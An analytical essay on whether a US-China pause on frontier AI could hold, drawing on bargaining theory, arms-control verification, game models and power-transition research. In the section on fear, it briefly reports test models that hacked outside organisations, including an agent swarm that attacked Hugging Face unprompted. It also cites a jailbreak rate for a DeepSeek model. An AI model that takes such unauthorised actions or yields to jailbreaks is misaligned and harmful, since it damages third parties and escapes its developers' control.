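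In Powell's model, a rising state must persuade its rival not to fight now by promising it benefits later, but it can credibly promise only what it would not take back once strong. Bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than everything the two sides save by not fighting. If war would destroy a fifth of what they are dividing, and both care about the long run, bargaining fails only if the rising state's chance of victory jumps by more than 25 percentage points in one period. Slow growth alone should therefore not cause a war between two well-informed governments.

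*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this to superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as a serious source of pre-emptive war in the period before one state gets there. If superintelligence does what people expect, the shift in power could be large enough to cause such a war. But a pause would hold back the technology that threatens to shift power so fast. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by limiting its own strength, because its rival then has less reason to attack. A ceiling on AI capability would limit both countries in this way, so a pause that works would ease the problem most likely to destroy it. It would do less about computing power, which can keep growing under the ceiling.

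A second commitment problem comes from the advantage of moving first. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back but prefer living in peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings do not help them as they do traders, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate later. In the invented example, suppose that the country that breaks out first gains an extra 0.10. China now needs a share of at least 0.45, and the United States will concede no more than 0.55. If the first mover's gain exceeds 0.15, no division satisfies both. Detection reduces this gain, which is why so much of the debate about a pause concerns inspectors. Fearon doubts that states often face a first-strike advantage large enough to rule out every deal. He expects it mostly to narrow the range of acceptable deals and make other problems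 harder to solve.

Promises can also fail inside a country. In another of Powell's models, the faction in power starts a war that is bad for the country. It does so because victory would help it stay in office, and its domestic opponents cannot credibly promise to compensate it for keeping the peace. A president or party leader could break a pause for the same reason, whatever share the country as a whole received.

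Very little would hold either government to its word. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the signatories would have no technical way to switch off one another's chips. A great power's main reason to comply would then be to protect its reputation, so k is probably small. Finke recommends a limit for a fixed period, after which an organisation set up at the start would decide the conditions for relaxing it. A signatory could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Finke chose four months because one developer has built a large data centre in about that time.

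A notice period only restrains a country that would withdraw openly rather than cheat in secret. Regular renegotiation would let each country's share of the benefits follow its share of power. But if China expects to be stronger at the next review, it will ask for more then, and the United States knows this when it signs.

### What each side hides

The other main reason for failure is that governments know things about themselves that they will not reveal. Suppose American officials believe that a race would bring China only 0.44, when the true figure is 0.50. They offer China 0.30 and expect it to stay, because they calculate that leaving is worth 0.29. China leaves, although the United States would have been willing to offer more. China could not have solved this by telling Washington the true figure, because it would also have had reason to claim 0.50 if it expected only 0.44.

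Fearon's best example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, and refused to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had said so, and revealing its plan of attack to convince them would have ruined the plan. A government with an unreleased AI model much better than its public ones would be in a similar position. It could prove its strength by demonstrating the model, but that would show its rival what is possible and might provoke tighter controls.

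But better information does not always save an agreement. Powell points out that Britain grew more willing to fight in 1939 because it learned that Hitler wanted more than it would ever concede. Inspections under a pause might likewise convince one government that the other was preparing to win an AI race.

*War Is in the Error Term*, by Erik Gartzke, objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. If hidden information causes war, the outcome of any one crisis is partly chance. The theory may identify terms that would make a pause fragile, but it can't be expected to predict when the pause would collapse.

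### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think fear of cheating cannot fully explain why states seldom limit their weapons, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect. They modelled one state that might arm and another that might monitor it. If monitoring revealed only whether the first state was arming, the two could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The monitoring state would lose nothing by agreeing, because it would see any violation at once and respond just as it would have without an agreement.

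Inspectors who can search a base for forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. The inspected state must therefore reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call these two requirements transparency and security, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both.

Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. Iraq was more or less complying, but proving it would have meant giving inspectors access that Iraq believed, with reason, the United States would use to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq went on obstructing the inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons. The United States invaded in 2003.

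According to Coe and Vaynman, the difficulty is worst when the forbidden activity is small, quick and easily mistaken for something innocent, or when it takes place next to other secrets. Inspectors can check a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs relatively easily by visiting a few large plants, but to check a ban on turning that material into bombs, they might have to enter many military bases. Closed governments also have more to lose from any visit than open ones.

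An AI pause has features of both bans. Data centres are large and conspicuous, and counting the chips inside one reveals fairly few secrets. Finding out what the chips are doing is much more intrusive, because the same machines may serve customers, train models and do military work. China's government is more secretive than America's, so it would probably find foreign inspectors harder to accept. American companies are ahead, so they have more valuable methods that an inspector could steal.

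Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed ways to check compliance that expose less. Inspectors could repeat a sample of a data centre's declared work in another centre that both sides trust. They could restrict the flow of data in and out of each group of chips, so that the chips can answer users' questions but cannot combine for a large training run. This requires access to the building but not to any code. A tamper-proof processor beside each chip could compare the chip's memory with its declared task. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

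Most of these methods still needed years of development when Scher and Thiergart wrote. They concluded that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. But if Coe and Vaynman are right, greater access makes an agreement unsafe for the country that grants it. A pause signed soon would have to rely on intrusive inspections, but several years of engineering might remove that need. That is a good reason to fund the engineering now, whatever one thinks of pauses.

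### What monitoring costs

Gan's estimate that a pause would become too expensive to police after about nineteen months comes from a game that combines several of these problems. Each country values survival at 1 point and control of advanced AI at another 4. The two share those 4 points equally unless one breaks out of the pause and the other doesn't respond, in which case the first takes them all. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one breaks out and 40 per cent if both race. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 points and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Under these assumptions, a pause that both keep is worth 2.5 points to each country, before the cost of monitoring, and an open race is worth 1.0. A successful breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that attempts it and leaves the other with 0.6.

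Both countries pay for monitoring at the start, then each decides whether to cheat. If monitors discover cheating in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both receive 1.0 points, as in an open race. A 32 per cent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating, because a country that cheats risks losing 1.5 points to gain 0.7. But at that rate of discovery, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

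Monitoring then takes more points from each country as computing power grows. At month 18, a pause with just enough monitoring is worth 1.04 points to each country, barely better than racing. At month 24 it is worth 0.70, and both would refuse the monitoring. The table gives the last month at which a planned three-year pause would still hold in Gan's game. The first six rows change one assumption at a time, and the last three make the countries equal in both capability and computing power.

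| Assumption | Last month |
|---|---|
| Main example: follower six months behind | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Equal countries, a six-month lead is decisive | cannot start |
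| Equal countries, a twelve-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal countries, an eighteen-month lead is decisive | 22.8 |

Cheating between equal countries needs a different test of success, because the cheat is ahead from the first day. If any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. Gan therefore asks how long a lead must be to be decisive, and the answer completely changes the result. Nobody knows whether a six-month lead in AI would be decisive.

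Gan's game gives a reason to worry about technical parity even when neither country has a grievance. Each country keeps the same share of control in the pause as it would win in an open race, and the pause saves both countries money and makes them safer. Neither is dissatisfied by Powell's definition, but the pause breaks down because a country gains more from a secret breakout than from a pause or an open race. Gan also contrasts this with the power shifts that Powell studied. During a pause, the visible gap between the countries stays the same while their hidden capacity to break out grows, so officials who watched only the models would see nothing wrong.

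Greater danger does not always help a pause last, either, although in the simple inequality a larger d always makes a country more willing to stay. When Gan raised the chance of catastrophe in a race to 80 per cent, the threat to restart became less believable. A country that discovered a breakout would rather stay paused than join such a race, and its rival would know it. The threat would become believable only after about six months of safety research, and the pause would then hold only until month 10.4. At a 28 per cent risk, the threat was believable from the start, but at the original cost of monitoring the pause was worth too little to last even a week.

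The game leaves out the exposure that worries Coe and Vaynman, which would presumably shorten the pause, and false alarms, which could end it by accident. It also treats one review at a time, so it leaves out the value that two governments might place on years of further cooperation. Its main example assumes that overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after three years and is still the first to reach AI better than top human scientists. If only finishing first counts, a cheating follower gains much less than it does in the game.

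Powell notes that a state facing the cost of guarding against a rival may do something worse than let an agreement lapse. It may go to war because it decides that one war would cost less than deterring the rival forever. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of permanent readiness against the Soviet Union might "drive us to war". He did not start one, and the United States paid for that readiness for decades.

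### What has no obvious price

Chips, market access and votes fit into q fairly easily, but standing is harder to include. Fearon and Powell would treat it as one more thing to bargain over. Fearon thinks states can divide almost any prize, if necessary by paying compensation or taking turns, and Powell shows that states could award even an indivisible prize by lottery instead of fighting over it. But a country that bought its rank or won it in a draw would not have the recognition it wanted. Fearon's own example suggests this. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a quarrel over who should be king of Spain, and nobody proposed that the candidates reign in alternate years, because that would have made a mockery of kingship.

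If China saw extra chips as a bribe, they would raise its material share but lower its standing, and the inequality does not show which effect is larger. After any failed pause, an analyst could choose a value for standing that made q too low. The bargaining view would then be as circular as its supporters say power transition theory is.

How much each country values control of advanced AI could decide whether the pause starts and how long it lasts. Gan sets this value at 4 points, which presumably include the rank that goes with control, but concedes that no evidence guides the choice. Raising it to 8 in the same formulas for both countries ends the pause at about month 11 instead of month 19. If only the follower values control at 8, the pause cannot start, because deterring the follower would take more monitoring than the leader is willing to accept. So a bargaining theorist still needs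 to know how much Chinese leaders care about their country's rank. Asking them in the negotiations would not settle this, since they could expect a better offer if they exaggerated.

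## The views that satisfaction is not needed: leverage and common danger

Some writers think a pause could last without anyone knowing how much Chinese leaders care about rank. Advocates of leverage want the United States to get so far ahead in AI that China would gain little by racing. Others expect both countries to keep an agreement, despite distrusting each other, because they fear losing control of AI. In the pause inequality, q ≥ p − k − d, leverage mainly lowers p, the share China expects from a race, while fear raises d, the danger a race would bring. Either way, the pause could last even if q, China's share under the pause, stayed small and China's complaints about the international order went unanswered.

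### Negotiating from a wider lead

McGuire thinks the Chinese government worries far more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists getting hold of dangerous AI. He thinks Beijing believes it can close an eight-month gap, so it is very unlikely to accept limits that would prevent this, or to obey them if it accepted them. Part of his evidence is the one official AI dialogue the two governments held under President Biden, in 2024. He says the United States sent technical experts with a list of shared risks, and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

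He also expects Beijing to treat any limit on AI as arms control, which it distrusts. Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they think concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes the same attitude at a meeting in Beijing. On hearing about American and Soviet coordination over nuclear weapons, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

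Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution reads the 2024 talks differently. On the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he called them "shambolic" and blamed poor preparation, which left the two sides with different ideas of the agenda. If Hass is right, the talks are weak evidence about what China would accept. A government that cared only about chips would have sent diplomats to complain about them, but a government that had never agreed to discuss anything else might have done the same.

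McGuire sees three ways for Washington to change China's mind. It could loosen export controls, let China catch up and hope it then kept its promises. He rejects this because it stakes American security on Chinese goodwill when Chinese cyberattacks and military operations that use AI may soon be the largest threat to the United States. Washington could also leave its policy alone and wait for an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements on a hotline and on nuclear testing only nine months after that crisis, and Chinese leaders have never experienced a similar one. McGuire rejects waiting too, because the disaster would have to be terrible enough to change Beijing's priorities.

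The remaining option is what McGuire calls "maximum pressure". The United States would close the routes by which Chinese firms still get American computing power, to extend its lead to eighteen or twenty-four months. In the meantime it could talk to China about safety, but not about export controls. Once the gap was wide and growing, McGuire expects Beijing, bargaining from weakness, to fear American AI enough to want a deal that put even modest limits on it. China would also be more likely to comply, because the United States could use its better models to detect and punish cheating. A wide lead would therefore raise k, the loss from a breakout, as well as lower p.

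A lead might also make the United States more willing to pause. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper testing, and make both governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and would gain from tighter controls on them, wants a lead of 12 to 24 months and thinks engagement with China on safety would go best from that position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Amodei, has since called for slower progress, with coordination between democracies and authoritarian governments as the last of three steps. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* sums up this camp's reasoning: if AI is about to start building its own successors, the United States can risk slowing down only if something slows China as well.

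Power transition theory gives the leverage view some support, since McGuire would in effect put China far behind the dominant power again, where Organski thought a challenger was least dangerous. But Organski meant far behind in national power as a whole. With a two-year lead in AI, the United States would still face an economy roughly its own size, with plenty of resources to withstand sanctions. Organski's argument does not really cover this case unless AI turns into military and economic power very quickly, as Anthropic expects it to.

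### How long a forced agreement would last

Suppose that American pressure leaves China expecting a share of 0.35 from a race instead of 0.50, in the invented units of the bargaining example. With k at 0.05 and d at 0.10, leaving the pause is then worth 0.20 to China. Suppose also that this value rises by 0.03 a year as China's chip industry grows. A pause that gave China 0.30 would last a little over three years. But a negotiator who knew China would settle for 0.21 might see no reason to offer 0.30, and at 0.21 the pause would last four months.

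Leverage makes a pause last only if the United States does not use it to reduce China's share. A pause might last well if the United States made a generous offer from a position of strength, but a power transition theorist would recommend something similar.

Gan's game produces a similar result. If the leader would win 55 per cent of the control over advanced AI in an open race, rather than 50 per cent, the last month in which the pause holds falls from 18.9 to 10.8. At 60 per cent, it falls to 2.9. A follower with a smaller share gains less from keeping the agreement, so it is more tempted to break out.

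However, a wider lead also gives the leader more time to respond to a breakout. How much more depends on what the follower loses. Gan finds that when the follower starts six months behind, a 10 per cent cut in either its own research or what it learns from the leader adds only about 0.6 months to the time it needs to catch a leader that has stopped. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, extends that time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader, a stand-in for better security at American companies, extends it to 14.9. McGuire wants the pressure to start well before any pause, which could build a larger lead than these cases allow for.

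With a lead like that, the United States could also pause alone and ask nothing of China. Gan estimates that a leader could stop for 12 months without losing first place, and that this would cut the risk of catastrophe from 80 per cent in an open race to 29 per cent. If the follower learned from the leader at half the usual rate, the pause could last about 15 months and the risk would fall to 18 per cent. The size of these gains is uncertain because Gan took the very high starting risk from the scenario behind Plan A. An American pause of about a year is the clearest case of a pause that does not need a satisfied China, but it would be far shorter than the five years in Plan A.

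The period when the gap was opening could be the hardest to get through. China would be the declining state in Fearon's account of preventive war, with a reason to act while it still could. McGuire would ask China to hold back while the United States gained the ability to threaten its security, and Washington could not commit itself to offering modest terms afterwards. In Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, democracies set the rules for AI, which would do little to reassure Beijing. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown and also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips, China's commerce ministry called his essay proof that America was seeking "technological hegemony".

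Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, try to avoid this problem. They concede that China will not sign a deal that keeps it in second place permanently, and propose that Washington threaten to throttle China's AI development to win a deal that binds both countries. If Washington dropped the threat in return for Chinese restraint, the agreement would not depend on keeping China far behind. This use of leverage is more promising than McGuire's, mostly because Goldstein and Salib accept that China's place in the final arrangement matters.

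### Whether pressure speeds up Chinese chipmaking

Critics of export controls, including chip-industry figures with an obvious interest in sales, argue that the controls lead China to learn to do without American chips. If so, pressure would lower p for a few years and then raise it.

According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), however, China was trying to make its own chips long before the American restrictions, and Beijing has signalled that it will make customers keep using Huawei's products even when they can buy foreign ones. Anthropic also says that China launched its main state programmes for the industry years before the controls. It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies say that the shortage of chips is holding them back. The controls may still have made China's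 effort more urgent, and they give domestic chipmakers customers who cannot buy elsewhere, but it is hard to believe that selling more American chips would persuade Beijing to stop developing its own.

Rhodium's projections, published on 2 December 2026, can be used to compare the two policies. They give the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms.

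| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals that let Chinese firms rent American computing power | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls, firmly enforced | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Even if the critics are right that strict controls turn slow growth in Chinese chipmaking into fast growth, the United States would have five times China's computing power in 2030. That is the same lead it would have if Washington had made deals and Chinese chipmaking had grown slowly. Until then, its lead would be much bigger with the controls than with the deals.

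A China that made its own chips would be much less exposed to further pressure, so Washington could hardly enforce an agreement with the same threat it had used to obtain one. In Gan's model, a follower that relies more on its own research also catches up faster, because its progress does not slow as it approaches the leader. If the share of its initial progress that comes from the leader falls from 81 per cent to 41 per cent, a pause holds only until month 2.5. A follower that learned nothing from the leader and still kept pace could not be deterred on terms both countries would accept, so the pause could not start. The leverage view therefore works best for a short pause that begins soon and poorly for one that begins in 2035.

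Washington has begun to apply some of this pressure. In November 2026, days before President Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule that stops Chinese developers from renting American computing power in overseas data centres. If leverage matters more than satisfaction, Beijing should become more willing to limit its own models as such measures take effect, even without an offer of more chips or a bigger role, and any agreement should come under strain when the gap narrows again. If satisfaction matters more, pressure should harden Beijing's position, and a pause might collapse over an insult or an unequal rule while the gap was still wide. It will be hard to tell which view is right unless US policy holds steady, and Rhodium thinks Washington will most likely waver between pressure and deals.

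### Fear in place of trust

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were still testing had hacked outside organisations. In the most serious case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter urging the US government to support international efforts to slow the automation of AI research.

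The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) against this background, before talks planned for that September. It argues that the two governments need not trust each other, as long as both understand how bad losing control of AI would be. The Chinese Communist Party's overriding interest is to stay in power, and it has suppressed every political threat it could find. A rogue AI that caused chaos across the country would be another such threat. So the Party could want limits on dangerous AI for the same reason it censors the internet, without any goodwill towards the United States or change in its view of American power.

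The Center for American Progress proposes five results for the talks: an emergency line for AI incidents, an agreed definition of a real security threat, a regular working group, a commitment to publish research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), and a joint statement by the two presidents. IFP, another think tank, would also use the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. None of these steps is a pause, and the report says that neither government has to accept one yet, only that both should have real options if human control begins to fail.

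*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) makes a similar case from the Chinese side. Xiao Qian, who is deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, expects the quickest progress on misuse by terrorists and criminals, where the two governments could list kinds of cyberattack that neither will tolerate. They could also address malfunctions of advanced AI by comparing testing methods and reporting incidents to each other. She sees the least political resistance to cooperation on wider social effects, such as harm to children and lost jobs. She also gives a reason to cooperate that is unrelated to superintelligence. If an AI system gave a false warning or launched a cyberattack by mistake, the other country might take it for a deliberate attack and retaliate before anyone had worked out what happened.

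But Xiao does not think shared danger is enough. She writes that official talks need "a minimum level of mutual confidence", and that it would help if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. The November rule was issued on the eve of the Shenzhen summit, the sort of timing she had warned against. She also aims only to keep competition from turning into avoidable crises, and does not propose a pause.

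Xiao has practical experience of cooperation without trust. For seven years Brookings and Tsinghua have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, and R. David Edelman, who takes part for Brookings, says it rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust. It has survived some very bad periods in relations between the two countries. But former officials and academics give up little by meeting, and their governments can disown whatever they say. A pause would require each government to give up something it badly wants, so the dialogue's survival is only weak evidence that a pause would last.

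### An agreement written for governments that distrust each other

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) rely much more heavily on fear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should move governments to act. Their draft agreement would stop the most dangerous AI development for as long as it takes to solve the safety problems, possibly decades.

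The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the limit is lower than what companies were already using. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth around $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored buildings. People could keep using existing models.

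A limit on computing power would not work for long by itself, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. The computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, developers could train a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 within the limit after about fifteen months. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into such improvements, and use interviews, whistleblowers and spying to monitor the few thousand or tens of thousands of people able to do it. They expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips, so inspectors would have to find existing chips as well as count new ones.

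Scher and colleagues admit that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to sign their agreement, and write that it must accommodate both countries' strategic interests. The United States would give up its technological lead, and a council with only the United States and China as its first members would govern the agreement. So an agreement designed around fear would also give China equal rank on its council. They justify the council by the two countries' power, not by China's wish for recognition. But if the agreement lasted, it would be very hard to tell whether fear or satisfaction had kept it going.

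### Whether both sides fear the same thing

In the bargaining example, China stays in a pause that gives it 0.30 only if d is at least 0.15. One can think of d as the extra chance of catastrophe from racing, multiplied by how bad the catastrophe would be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume a 15 per cent risk from racing in their model. If losing control of AI would be as bad for China as the whole prize is good, that risk is just large enough to keep China in the pause. If Chinese leaders put the risk at 5 per cent, they would stay only if they thought the catastrophe at least three times as bad as the prize is good. That is easy to accept for people who have extinction in mind, but not for an official who imagines a bad month of cyberattacks.

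Roussel and colleagues find that a pause serves both countries' interests once each thinks losing control would be harmful enough, but they identify two situations in which this fear may not produce a pause. When the countries are nearly level, each may race because it fears the other winning more than it fears losing control. When one is well ahead, the leader may pause while the follower, which is less afraid of losing control and sees a chance to overtake, keeps going. Widening the gap, as McGuire recommends, could therefore replace the first problem with the second. In their model, a pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain a smaller advantage, which suggests that an assurance about what the winner would do might help as much as another frightening demonstration of the danger.

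Fear of falling behind is strong in Washington as well. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." McGuire describes Beijing as reasoning the same way about the United States.

It also matters whose AI each government fears. The Center for American Progress thinks the Party probably feels in control of China's laboratories but fears that an American company under pressure from investors will release a system it cannot control. Anthropic instead sees the danger in Chinese laboratories. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025, and that under a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model obeyed 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

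If each government fears only the other's laboratories, both have reason to sign a pause, since it restrains the side each considers dangerous. But each would see a secret project of its own as safe, so d would count only the chance that the other side discovered the project and resumed racing. Such fear gives governments more reason to sign an agreement than to keep it, so compliance would depend mostly on verification.

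Fear can also fade, because several quiet years might persuade one government that the warnings were exaggerated or that its own scientists had solved the problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that no state gains if a rival loses control of superintelligence, so all have reason to share solutions. During the Cold War, the United States shared information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The Center for American Progress wants American laboratories to publish some of their safety research even if China publishes nothing. Sharing would help keep the two governments' estimates of the danger close. But it would also make racing look safer to both, which would end a pause that rested on fear alone. Ending the pause would be good if the danger had really passed, but very bad if a government had merely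 stopped believing in it.

The incidents of July 2026 were an early test of the common-danger view, because they made the risk much more visible while the disputes over chips and copying continued. At the White House summit in September, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. So two months after the disclosures, fear had led the presidents to discuss the subject but had not produced limits. This gives little support to the satisfaction view either, since the United States was more visibly reluctant than China.

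A serious accident in a Chinese AI lab would be a better test, because it would make the Party doubt its control over its own developers. If Beijing then accepted inspectors while American chip controls stayed in place, and without asking for equal rank in the inspecting body, that would be strong evidence against the view that China must be satisfied for a pause to last. If Beijing still asked for relief from the controls or an equal say before agreeing to anything, fear would not have been enough to win its agreement.

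## Whether satisfaction predicts peace between rising and dominant powers

Most of the evidence about satisfaction comes from the history of war. Political scientists have compared pairs of states to see whether a rising state's view of the international order helps to predict fighting, after accounting for each side's strength. If it does not, a negotiator could ignore what Beijing thinks of the order and watch capabilities instead. Scholars have argued about this for decades. In 1998 Lemke and Reed published *Power is not Satisfaction*, and Oneal, De Soysa and Park answered with *But Power and Wealth are Satisfying*. If growing stronger makes a state more satisfied, some of the apparent effect of satisfaction is an effect of power.

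### Overtaking and war

In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler studied pairs of the strongest states from the 1860s to the 1970s, measuring power by national output. They separated periods when one state was clearly weaker from periods when the two were level, then checked whether one had overtaken the other.

| Balance between the two states | Periods without war | Periods with war |
|---|---|---|
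| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Level, no overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Level, one overtook the other | 5 | 5 |

All five cases of war occurred when one state overtook the other in power. If the twenty cases were independent, this would happen by chance about one time in sixty. But the same few countries appear repeatedly, and the five cases come from no more than four wars, so the evidence is weaker than that. Equally powerful states stayed at peace when neither overtook the other, which suggests that equality alone does not lead to war.

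The other five overtakings passed without war, and the balance of power cannot explain why. The table does not record satisfaction, so it cannot support the explanation power transition theorists would give, that those rising states were satisfied.

Organski had also expected a challenger to attack shortly before it caught up with the dominant power, but the wars came after the challenger had moved ahead. Greve and Levy (2018), in *Power Transitions, Status Dissatisfaction, and War*, point out that a rising state does better to wait, while a declining state has a reason to attack first.

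In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts* (1999), DiCicco and Levy judged research on power transition theory by whether scholars responded to awkward findings with revisions that predicted something new or only with ad hoc fixes, a standard they took from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. They thought the research had progressed overall, but saw signs of decay in its account of when wars between rising and dominant powers start, who starts them and why. That is a serious weakness for planning a pause, because planners would need to know which side is likely to leave first.

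### Tests that include satisfaction

In his 1991 article *Alliance Transitions and Great Power War*, Woosang Kim added the help each great power could expect from its allies to the measure of its power. He also measured the challenger's satisfaction by how closely its alliances matched the dominant power's. War was more likely when the two sides were roughly equal in power and their alliances differed. Whether one state was overtaking the other made no clear difference.

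Kim and Morrow (1992), in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, explained why overtaking might not matter. In their model, a rising state becomes readier to fight as it tolerates more risk, expects war to do it less damage and values the status quo less. This result can fail when the rising state is nearly content or gets very little from the status quo. Reaching equal power has no special effect. A predictable rise to 70 per cent of the declining state's strength should produce new demands, just as a rise to 100 or 130 per cent does. The declining state should grant these demands as they come, so grievances should not build up for decades and then suddenly lead to war.

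Kim and Morrow also doubt that anyone starts a world war on purpose. The Thirty Years' War began as a Bohemian revolt and the First World War as an Austrian attack on Serbia, and both grew because other powers joined in. They argue that a power transition can set off a small war, but whether it spreads depends on other powers' alliances and interests.

Other researchers used military spending as a sign of dissatisfaction. In *Power parity, commitment to change, and war* (1996), Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner treated an unusual military build-up as a sign that a state was committed to changing the status quo. They found strong support for the idea that parity and such a commitment together lead to war, both among the major powers and among a smaller group of minor ones. In a chapter of *Parity and War*, published the same year, Werner and Kugler thought the danger near parity came when the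 challenger armed faster than the dominant power.

The world has had very few dominant powers, so Lemke looked for more cases. In his 2002 book *Regions of War and Peace*, he treated South America, the Middle East, the Far East and Africa as containing smaller hierarchies, each with a local dominant power. Parity and unusual military build-ups were associated with war there too, although minor powers, especially in Africa, fought less often than the great-power record would suggest. DiCicco and Levy had already singled out an earlier version of this extension as real progress. It made predictions about many wars that Organski's original theory did not cover.

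Sample (2018), in *Power, Wealth, and Satisfaction*, addresses the problem behind the 1998 exchange. Sample argues that the power and wealth a growing state gains have different effects. More power changes a state's place in the system, which may unsettle its relations with others, while more wealth tends to make it satisfied. However, a territorial dispute between two states is a strong source of dissatisfaction, whatever either thinks of the wider order. Sample tested this argument on pairs of states with a realistic chance of conflict from 1950 to 2001, and the evidence strongly supported it.

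No state overtook the United States in those years, so Sample's test is better evidence about ordinary conflicts than about power transitions. But it suggests that an AI pause could fail for reasons that have little to do with AI. A richer China might be fairly content with the world economy and the terms of the pause, and still abandon the pause in a crisis over Taiwan.

These studies give some reason to think satisfaction matters, since states that look dissatisfied seem to fight more often, even when researchers control for power. How much weight this finding deserves depends on what the measures of satisfaction capture. Scholars also still disagree about whether parity or a large imbalance of power is more likely to trigger military disputes, according to *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025).

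### A small example of alliance similarity

According to an essay on E-International Relations, the signs of dissatisfaction Organski first suggested were having no alliance with the dominant power and having had no part in creating the international order. Later researchers wanted a numerical measure and most often used the similarity between two states' alliances, on the assumption that states with the same allies probably want the same things.

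Suppose there are five other countries, A to E. A defence pact scores 3, a promise of neutrality 2, an agreement to consult 1, and no alliance 0.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant power | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rising power | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Difference | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The differences add up to 11, out of a possible 15. A common formula, called the S-score, turns this into a number between −1 for opposite alliances and +1 for identical ones:

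S = 1 − 2 × (11 ÷ 15) = −0.47

The rising power therefore looks dissatisfied. If it cancels both its agreements, the differences fall to 9 and its score rises to −0.20, though it has come no closer to the dominant power. If the dominant power then drops two of its three pacts, the score rises to +0.60, even though the rising power has done nothing more and may hate the order as much as ever. If researchers instead add a hundred small countries allied with neither side, the original score of −0.47 becomes +0.93.

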